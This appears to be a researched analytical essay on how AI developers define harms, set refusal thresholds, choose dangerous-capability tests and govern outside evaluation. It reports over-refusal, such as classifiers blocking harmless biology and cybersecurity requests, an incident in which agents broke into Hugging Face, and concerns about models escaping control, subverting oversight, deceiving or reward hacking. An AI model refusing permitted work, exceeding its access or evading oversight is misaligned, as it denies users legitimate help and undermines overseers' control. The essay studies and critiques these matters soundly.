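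Practical limits also affect the categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier whose developers merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories so that each would have enough training examples. They also widened the category for specialised advice. If a classifier gives one score for two merged hazards, an operator cannot be strict about one and lenient about the other, so both get the same treatment because of a shortage of data, whether or not they deserve it.

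Using a public list of harm categories makes results easier to compare, but it also means adopting somebody else's choices, as does using a fairness toolkit's default settings. Developers often present such a list as neutral. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) explains that its developers adopted an existing list because one of their own might introduce "its own biases and inconsistencies".

Guard models that take their policy as a written prompt avoid this, because each operator can describe what to block, but the operator's rules may have little to do with harm. *DynaGuard* (2025) sorts 5,000 rules for such a model into five categories, none of which overlaps with established lists of harms. One rule requires a chatbot to use the phrase "leader in innovation" when it discusses the company. A flag from such a classifier means only that a message broke the operator's rules, so readers need to know those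 rules to interpret a report that a chatbot had no violations.

Hartmann and colleagues observe that these models shift the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track changes to prompts no better than they tracked changes to models. That seems a fair criticism of current practice, but the problem is easier to fix than the one with Perspective, because an operator can publish the policy and date each change.

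When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against requests about developing the most advanced language models, and people argued over whether that category should be restricted at all. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's concern about speeding up AI development, although Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risks were. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the safeguards made the model less effective. After an outcry, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see whenever a safeguard took effect. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the category altogether. Visible safeguards address the complaint about secrecy, but people who think that research on language models is not a harm will still object.

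### Safe requests that get refused

When a model refuses a harmless request, developers call it over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means to stop a running program. XSTest, a widely used test, contains 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones.

*Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in safety classifier that refused all but one of the unsafe prompts in XSTest (99.5%) but also wrongly refused 170 of the safe ones (68%). The model could also be set to refuse everything, which would have blocked the last unsafe prompt along with the other 80 safe ones. The trade-off was much milder in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), where a method for making a model safer raised its wrongful refusals from 37 safe prompts (14.8%) to 41 (16.4%). XSTest's safe prompts are designed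 to be easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the same models would probably refuse a much smaller share of safe prompts in everyday use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives far lower figures. The company's recent models refused between 0% and 1.54% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects across seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none without added instructions and 0.34% with the instructions it has on Anthropic's website. But Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the figures count only the model's own refusals and exclude requests that a separate classifier would stop.

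Those classifiers could be very sensitive. After Fable 5 launched, SC Media reported a complaint from IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti that it rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average.

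*What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the choice of sessions as the unit matters. A session may be a single question or an agent working for hours and making hundreds of requests. If a classifier has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping each request, it will interrupt 0.1% of sessions with one request and about 18% of sessions with 200. The average over all sessions can therefore be low even when people running long tasks are often interrupted.

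### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin blocks more legitimate work but lets fewer harmful requests through.

Anthropic went further in biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic also said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

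The threshold formula supports the first reason if the harm estimate is roughly right. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The system also made false alarms less harmful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the software passed flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Suppose that a refusal does a user 10 units of harm, a weaker answer does 2 and a miss does 10,000. Passing requests on then lowers the best threshold from about 0.1% to 0.02%, so a developer who makes false alarms less harmful has good reason to accept more of them.

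But under the same formula, anyone who considers a miss bad enough can justify blocking almost everything, and nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. False alarms can also do much more harm than annoying people. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. If a classifier delays a drug like that, the delay harms patients.

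Anthropic's argument therefore justified a temporary block better than a permanent one. At launch, biologists could still use the older models, so the block left them little worse off than a delayed release would have. The longer it lasted, the more useful work they would lose. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that were blocked and sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

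The improvement came from a better definition and better training, which can reduce false alarms without increasing misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm, but its announcement doesn't include figures for misses before and after. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% improvement came from greater precision and how much from accepting more risk.

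Which users face the remaining false alarms also depends on whom the developer trusts. Anthropic lets qualifying security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, for work such as analysing malicious software. This makes sense under the formula, because a request from a vetted professional is less likely to be harmful than the same request from a stranger. But a student or hobbyist who doesn't qualify may ask the same question for equally innocent reasons and still be blocked.

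## Choosing which dangerous capabilities to test and what result triggers action

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 because of the results of capability evaluations, which developers use to decide how strict their other safeguards need to be. Before running one, a developer has to decide which dangers are worth testing for and how alarming a result must be to trigger action.

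The largest developers publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). A typical framework lists dangerous abilities and describes a capability threshold for each, the level at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed.

### Which dangers make the list

The latest frameworks from three leading developers are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Union also lists risks in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires developers to assess four specific risks and to look for others. In the table, "research only" means that OpenAI studies a risk but has set no threshold for it.

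| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | No | No | Yes, as exploratory | Yes |

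Only chemical and biological weapons have a plain "yes" in every column. The companies build similar models and read much of the same research, so most of the differences probably come from what each company thinks a framework is for.

OpenAI explains its selection most fully. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.

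People who agree on all the facts about a model could still reject these criteria. Anyone who worries about slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections, has a reason to object to the fifth criterion. The second does not concern how dangerous an ability is, so a plausible and severe risk could stay off the list because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI would presumably reply that a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger anything. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

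OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion did not fit the new criteria. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

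Five months later, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google also developed new tests for this ability. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point about solutions at the level of society, but took it as a reason to drop the category rather than keep it with lighter protections.

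OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy the EU Code and a California law, which covers all four of the Code's risks. The document counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the other framework. It describes three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a released model may work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand.

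The argument is reasonable for influence operations. Monitoring can show whether a network of fake accounts reaches anybody, which a laboratory test of a model's persuasiveness can't. But monitoring starts only after release, and without a threshold, no test result would oblige the company to hold a model back.

Anthropic's list is short because its policy covers only catastrophes, by which it means harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February 2026 version removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". Anthropic still addresses omitted risks outside the policy.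 It blocks many cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and has a separate document for its legal duties. But the policy names no level of hacking ability at which the company must do more.

A named capability threshold can lead a developer to restrict its own work, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its highest cyber threshold, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and its strictest security for all work involving the model. A significant number of research jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Both decisions were partly a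 response to a separate incident in which its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

Public tests also have gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably it performs. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Developers test some of these abilities privately, so this finding applies only to tests that outsiders can check. The gap also fits OpenAI's worry about measurability, because writing a question with a known answer is much easier than testing whether a model would escape its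 operators.

### What a test score means

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) wants people to read safety evaluations as they would laboratory experiments, asking what the test measured and what claims that supports. Some biology evaluations check whether a model can spot errors that researchers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. A good score is not direct evidence that the model could help a novice work out why an experiment failed, although the two abilities may overlap. The form of the question also affects the result, since many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome.

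METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a widely quoted measure of AI ability called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this decline to find each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it was a little under an hour. By late 2026 the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

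The hours are human working time, not the time the model takes. The 50% is a choice, and changing it changes the answer enormously. Suppose a model has a 10-hour horizon at 50%, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6\,(\log_2 10 - \log_2 t)}}$$

The logarithms are to base 2, so each halving of the task lowers the exponent by 0.6, which makes success more likely. To find the horizon at another success rate $q$, set the probability to $q$ and solve for $t$:

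$$t = 10 \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/0.6}$$

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which reduce 10 hours to about 2 hours.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 50 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | about 2 hours |
| 90% | about 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 3 minutes |

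The last row is an extrapolation. To check it, researchers would need hundreds of very short tasks, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time fails only once in a hundred attempts. With so few failures, a few badly written tasks could account for most of them. The curve also assumes that reliability keeps rising smoothly as tasks get shorter, but a model with an unusual weakness might fail 2% of even the easiest tasks.

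The right row depends on what someone fears. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network can try many times and needs to succeed once. If each attempt at a 50-hour job has a 20% chance, ten independent attempts have a chance of at least one success of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

For this criminal, the 20% row understates the danger and the 99% row is irrelevant. The calculation assumes that the attempts fail for different reasons, that a failure doesn't alert the victim, and that the criminal can recognise success, which is easy with a break-in. Someone trying to make a pathogen may have no safe way to find out which of ten sets of instructions is correct, so a low success rate offers more protection in that case. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records unsupervised should look at the 99% row or an even higher success rate.

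OpenAI's testing rules are suited to assessing criminal misuse. OpenAI tests its models with refusals almost entirely removed and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of them. It still treats the capability it measures as a minimum, because people keep finding ways to get more from a model after its release.

Testers also have to decide whether a model must succeed once or every time. A model might answer 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% when it has to be right across repeated tries and reworded versions of each question. The first figure estimates how often a single answer will be right, while the second estimates the share of questions on which a person could rely on the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, requiring consistency would make a model look safer to release, and someone who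 wanted to release it could defend the requirement as more rigorous.

All of these numbers depend on sound tests. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested concept. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Leaving these out matters a great deal near a threshold. Suppose a developer will act if a model scores 65% on a test with 100 questions, and the model scores 60%. The margin of error is

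$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.096$$

or almost ten points either way, so the test can't show on which side of the line the model falls. Academic benchmarks are not the tests that developers use to decide on a release, though there is little reason to assume that the private ones avoid the same faults.

Tests of agents have further problems. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Caban also argues that faults compound from stage to stage. If writing the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating the users loses 20% and judging the answers loses 25%, at most 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rough bound, and nobody has a good way to measure "valid signal" at each stage. The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because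 a test that idle agents can pass makes models look more capable and would cause false alarms about danger, while a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability would miss a real danger.

### The level that triggers action

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle how much ability is too much. All three companies have thresholds for AI that takes over AI research. They fear such AI could make models more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. The table shows Anthropic's single threshold, the higher of OpenAI's two, and Google DeepMind's two separate thresholds. A model can meet the Anthropic or OpenAI threshold in either of two ways.

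| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Progress at double the normal rate |
| OpenAI | A research agent better than any human scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly equal cost | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past |

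A model that could replace every researcher, but at three times the cost of employing them, would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's higher one, though OpenAI also has a lower threshold with lighter requirements. The companies are worried about the same thing, and their thresholds differ because they chose different points at which to act, not because any of them made a factual mistake.

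Anthropic defines its threshold in the most detail, so the choices in it are easier to find. The replacement test applies to the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers. A model that did 95% of their work would not count, even if the remaining 5% was approving the model's work. Setting the cost limit at five times the human cost is a judgment about when AI labour becomes a practical substitute. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, the limit is $2.5 million. A system that did the same work for $2.6 million would not count, although a rich company in a hurry might pay for it.

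The second test requires AI's overall capabilities to be improving, or about to improve, at double speed. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

"Double" has a technical meaning here. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in scale. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years into one, so it takes an 81-fold increase and not an 18-fold one. An 18-fold increase would be only

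$$\frac{\log 18}{\log 9} \approx 1.3$$

normal years of progress. The bar is higher still if AI speeds up research but not the building of chip factories and data centres. Computing power would then still grow 3-fold, and efficiency would have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest. That is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. A reader who took "double" to mean that researchers had become twice as productive would badly underestimate the change, and Anthropic warns that the two are different.

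"Overall capabilities" is also a construct, and somebody has to decide which abilities it includes and how much each one counts. If a model improved very fast at mathematics and hardly at all at managing a project, whether its overall progress had doubled would depend on the weight given to each ability.

Anthropic also does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else cancels out the gain. For example, the tools might make research three times as fast while the remaining problems are three times as hard, so progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic excludes this case because the old pace may well continue. That makes sense for someone worried about a runaway acceleration, which the company says is the threshold's purpose. Someone worried about humans losing track of how their AI systems are built would probably count it, because AI would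 be doing most of the work whatever the pace. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Thresholds for weapons depend heavily on a baseline, since a model's help only matters compared with what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of making a weapon without AI, 4% with a 2023 model and 5% with a new model. The new model adds three percentage points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the 2023 model. A fixed baseline at least stops each new model from looking harmless because it is only slightly better than the last.

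A company can again compare itself with rivals when it decides how to respond. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker protections, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its own protections stay stronger than the rival's. Both positions are defensible for one company deciding alone, but if every developer reasoned as Google DeepMind does, the least careful one would influence everyone's safeguards.

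The words for how bad the harm must be also leave choices unstated. Google DeepMind has one threshold for "significant" harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises the lower threshold but criticises the company for not explaining the difference. Severe harm would presumably include 50,000 deaths but not five. Whoever applies the framework has to decide where between those figures severe harm begins.

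How much a threshold matters depends on the action attached to it. Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is easier to reach than OpenAI's, but reaching it obliges Anthropic to do less. When a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If its models cross the research threshold, Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more closely, research much stronger security and publish a report on the risks. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them alone. It commits to delaying a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

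### Fixed tests or argued cases

A developer can decide in advance what score on a test will count as crossing a threshold. Or it can ask its staff to look at all the evidence and write an argument, often called a safety case, for why a model is safe enough. Anthropic moved towards the second approach in October 2024, and has since required a case that a model is far enough from a threshold instead of relying on tests specified beforehand.

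Anthropic explained that tests written in advance may miss new risks, or may signal danger well before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it made little sense to ask the board to approve each one. The current policy extends the idea to safeguards, because Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. It now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that its models will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

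A company can have good reasons to change a threshold after setting it. Suppose a company had decided in 2023 to treat a model as dangerous if it answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. A later model might reach 80% only because the questions had leaked into its training data. Another might score 78% and still be excellent at guiding a novice through laboratory work, which the questions didn't cover. Sticking to the 80% threshold would be a mistake in both cases.

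But an argued case gives the people who write it much more freedom, and they usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic had noticed a related problem with its old policy. Williams and Freund report that crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A fixed test limits this temptation because a score of 83% is hard to present as less than 80%, while it is easier to conclude after a long discussion that the evidence falls just short. Anthropic responded by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe, which weakens both the incentive to deny it and the protection.

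Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that outsiders have enough information to do this yet. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI and about companies and evaluators in general, not about Anthropic's change of method. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. An outsider who is told only that experts examined a model and found the risk acceptable has to trust their judgment, and cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

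Cotra proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own view. Competitors could learn which safety methods work. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from moving fast, could propose a different balance between safety and speed. Not everything can be public, because companies have trade secrets, and METR did not publish its own prompts or code. The limits are tighter for weapons, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help somebody make one.

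The objection applies to fixed tests as well. A company that announces only that a model scored below its limit is also asking for trust, because nobody outside knows what the questions were or how hard the testers tried. So whether outsiders can see the evidence matters more than whether the company offers a score or an argument. Still, a fixed test has an advantage over even a fully published argument, because the company has to say what a result will mean before it knows the result or how much a delay would cost.

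A developer can keep that advantage without letting a single test settle the decision. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests. An internal group then reviews the results and can order deeper studies before the company's leaders decide. The weakness is that the group can judge a model to be below the threshold even after it has passed the indicative score. A stricter version would apply the stronger safeguards automatically at that score and lift them only if the company published a convincing case that the test result was misleading.

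In its legal framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The error-weighting formula used for safety classifiers supports that policy when the stakes are high. If missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the company should act on a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. But a test with a margin of error of ten points can hardly ever push the probability below 1%. A company that followed this rule strictly would soon treat every new model as dangerous, regardless of its test results.

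## Who makes these choices

OpenAI wrote its own rule for models it cannot show to be safe, and it can change that rule. With other proxies, it is less obvious who made the choice. A fairness metric may be a software default, and the label "toxic" may have been applied by a temporary worker following someone else's instructions. The table shows what the main participants can usually decide and who can overrule them.

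| Who | What they can decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Which outcome to predict and which data to use | Managers and clients |
| Annotators | How to label cases that the instructions leave open | Whoever writes the instructions, or a majority of other annotators |
| Tool vendor | Which metrics a tool offers and its default settings | Customers who change the settings or the tool |
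| Company leaders and board | Safety thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one | Courts and regulators, where a law applies |
| Outside evaluator | Methods and conclusions, within the access it has | The company, by refusing access or removing evidence |
| Standards body | Recommended definitions and tests | Anyone whom no law or contract binds to follow them |
| Government | What the law requires and what public agencies buy | Legislatures, courts and later governments |

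Product teams can have more influence than their rank suggests, since a board usually sees a measure only after a team has built it.

### Settling for the data at hand

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One project was for a business that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or limited credit. The business wanted to supply better "leads", so the team had to decide what made a lead good. Dealers cared about whether they could arrange a loan for the person, but the team lacked adequate data on that, so it defined a good lead as someone whose credit score was above a cut-off.

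The substitution could greatly affect someone with a low score and a steady job, whom a dealer might gladly have financed. But the team did not treat it as a question of fairness. Passi and Barocas found that people kept renegotiating the target as they learned what data they had and what the business would accept, and that they rarely considered ethics explicitly when doing so.

A single project can't show how often this happens, but *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) found similar pressures more widely, through interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance metrics and deciding which groups to compare. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalised groups. People who agree to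 take part in a fairness workshop probably care more about fairness than most of their colleagues do, so other teams may give these choices even less thought.

Annotators have less freedom than their effect on the labels might suggest. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. They found that the categories came from people higher up, and that annotators mostly took them for granted. This complicates the finding by Wallach and colleagues that crowdworkers end up defining what a stereotype is. Annotators have to supply the definition when the instructions are vague, but the client supplies it when they are detailed. An auditor who asks only about the annotators' backgrounds will miss the client's role.

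### Moving a safety threshold

Companies do name who decides the thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot veto a new threshold, but it can elect a majority of the board, so it could eventually replace directors who approved a bad one. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a particular model is safely below a threshold.

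OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the company's chief executive more discretion. An internal group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

At both companies, the chief executive has a leading role in decisions about a single model. The companies differ more in how they change the policy itself. One board must approve a change, so it has to hear the case for it first. The other can only reverse a decision, so it has to notice the change and be willing to undo it. Under both arrangements, the decision stays with people who stand to gain from releasing the model.

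Governments have so far left the thresholds mostly to the companies. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could raise a threshold and still comply, as long as it explained why.

### Evaluators inside the company

In the past, outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It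 hopes to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt the proposal.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access. The following month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

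OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal in how much the evaluators can choose.

| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | What the evaluator can choose | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | How to assess them and what to conclude | Redactions in preset categories |
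| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Priorities, searches and experiments within that run | Access beyond the agreed run and resources |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Methods and conclusions | Redactions, and formal confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Some tests of its own on the available models | Requests for more access, approval of staff, redactions |

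Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is closer to a consultant. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work.

The evaluators working with OpenAI can do more than check the company's results, but none has a free choice of what to investigate. METR comes closest, because if it suspects that a model is hiding mistakes, it can design a search for them without waiting for OpenAI to define the problem. Apollo has to address four claims, among them that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that monitors would detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. It can choose how to test these claims, but the pilot would not cover a different danger.

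Transluce's position is the most restricted of the three. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well selected internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Reviewing selected tests can expose a bad measure, but it is much less likely to reveal that OpenAI has no test at all for something important. Transluce may run some evaluations of its own, which helps, but it can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to the board's safety committee.

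Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators can't ask for data about a problem they don't know exists, and Von Arx values conversations with employees because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

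OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of standards. Under the Transluce agreement, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions, so refusals will at least be visible.

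### A dispute over 1.97

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic show how far an evaluator can challenge a company's reading of its own number. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on progress at twice the normal rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly have passed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one main indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

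Both descriptions of 1.97 are arithmetically correct, but the estimate is uncertain and so close to the cutoff that "not yet" implies a margin the data don't support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

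METR also published its own estimate of the speed-up, based mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic had built, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

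METR therefore adopted the company's question and most of its way of measuring the answer, but it could choose how to analyse the data and show how much the answer depended on that choice. Its role went beyond checking the arithmetic but did not include deciding whether speed on well-specified tasks was the right thing to measure.

Readers can follow only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could state those conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

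### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

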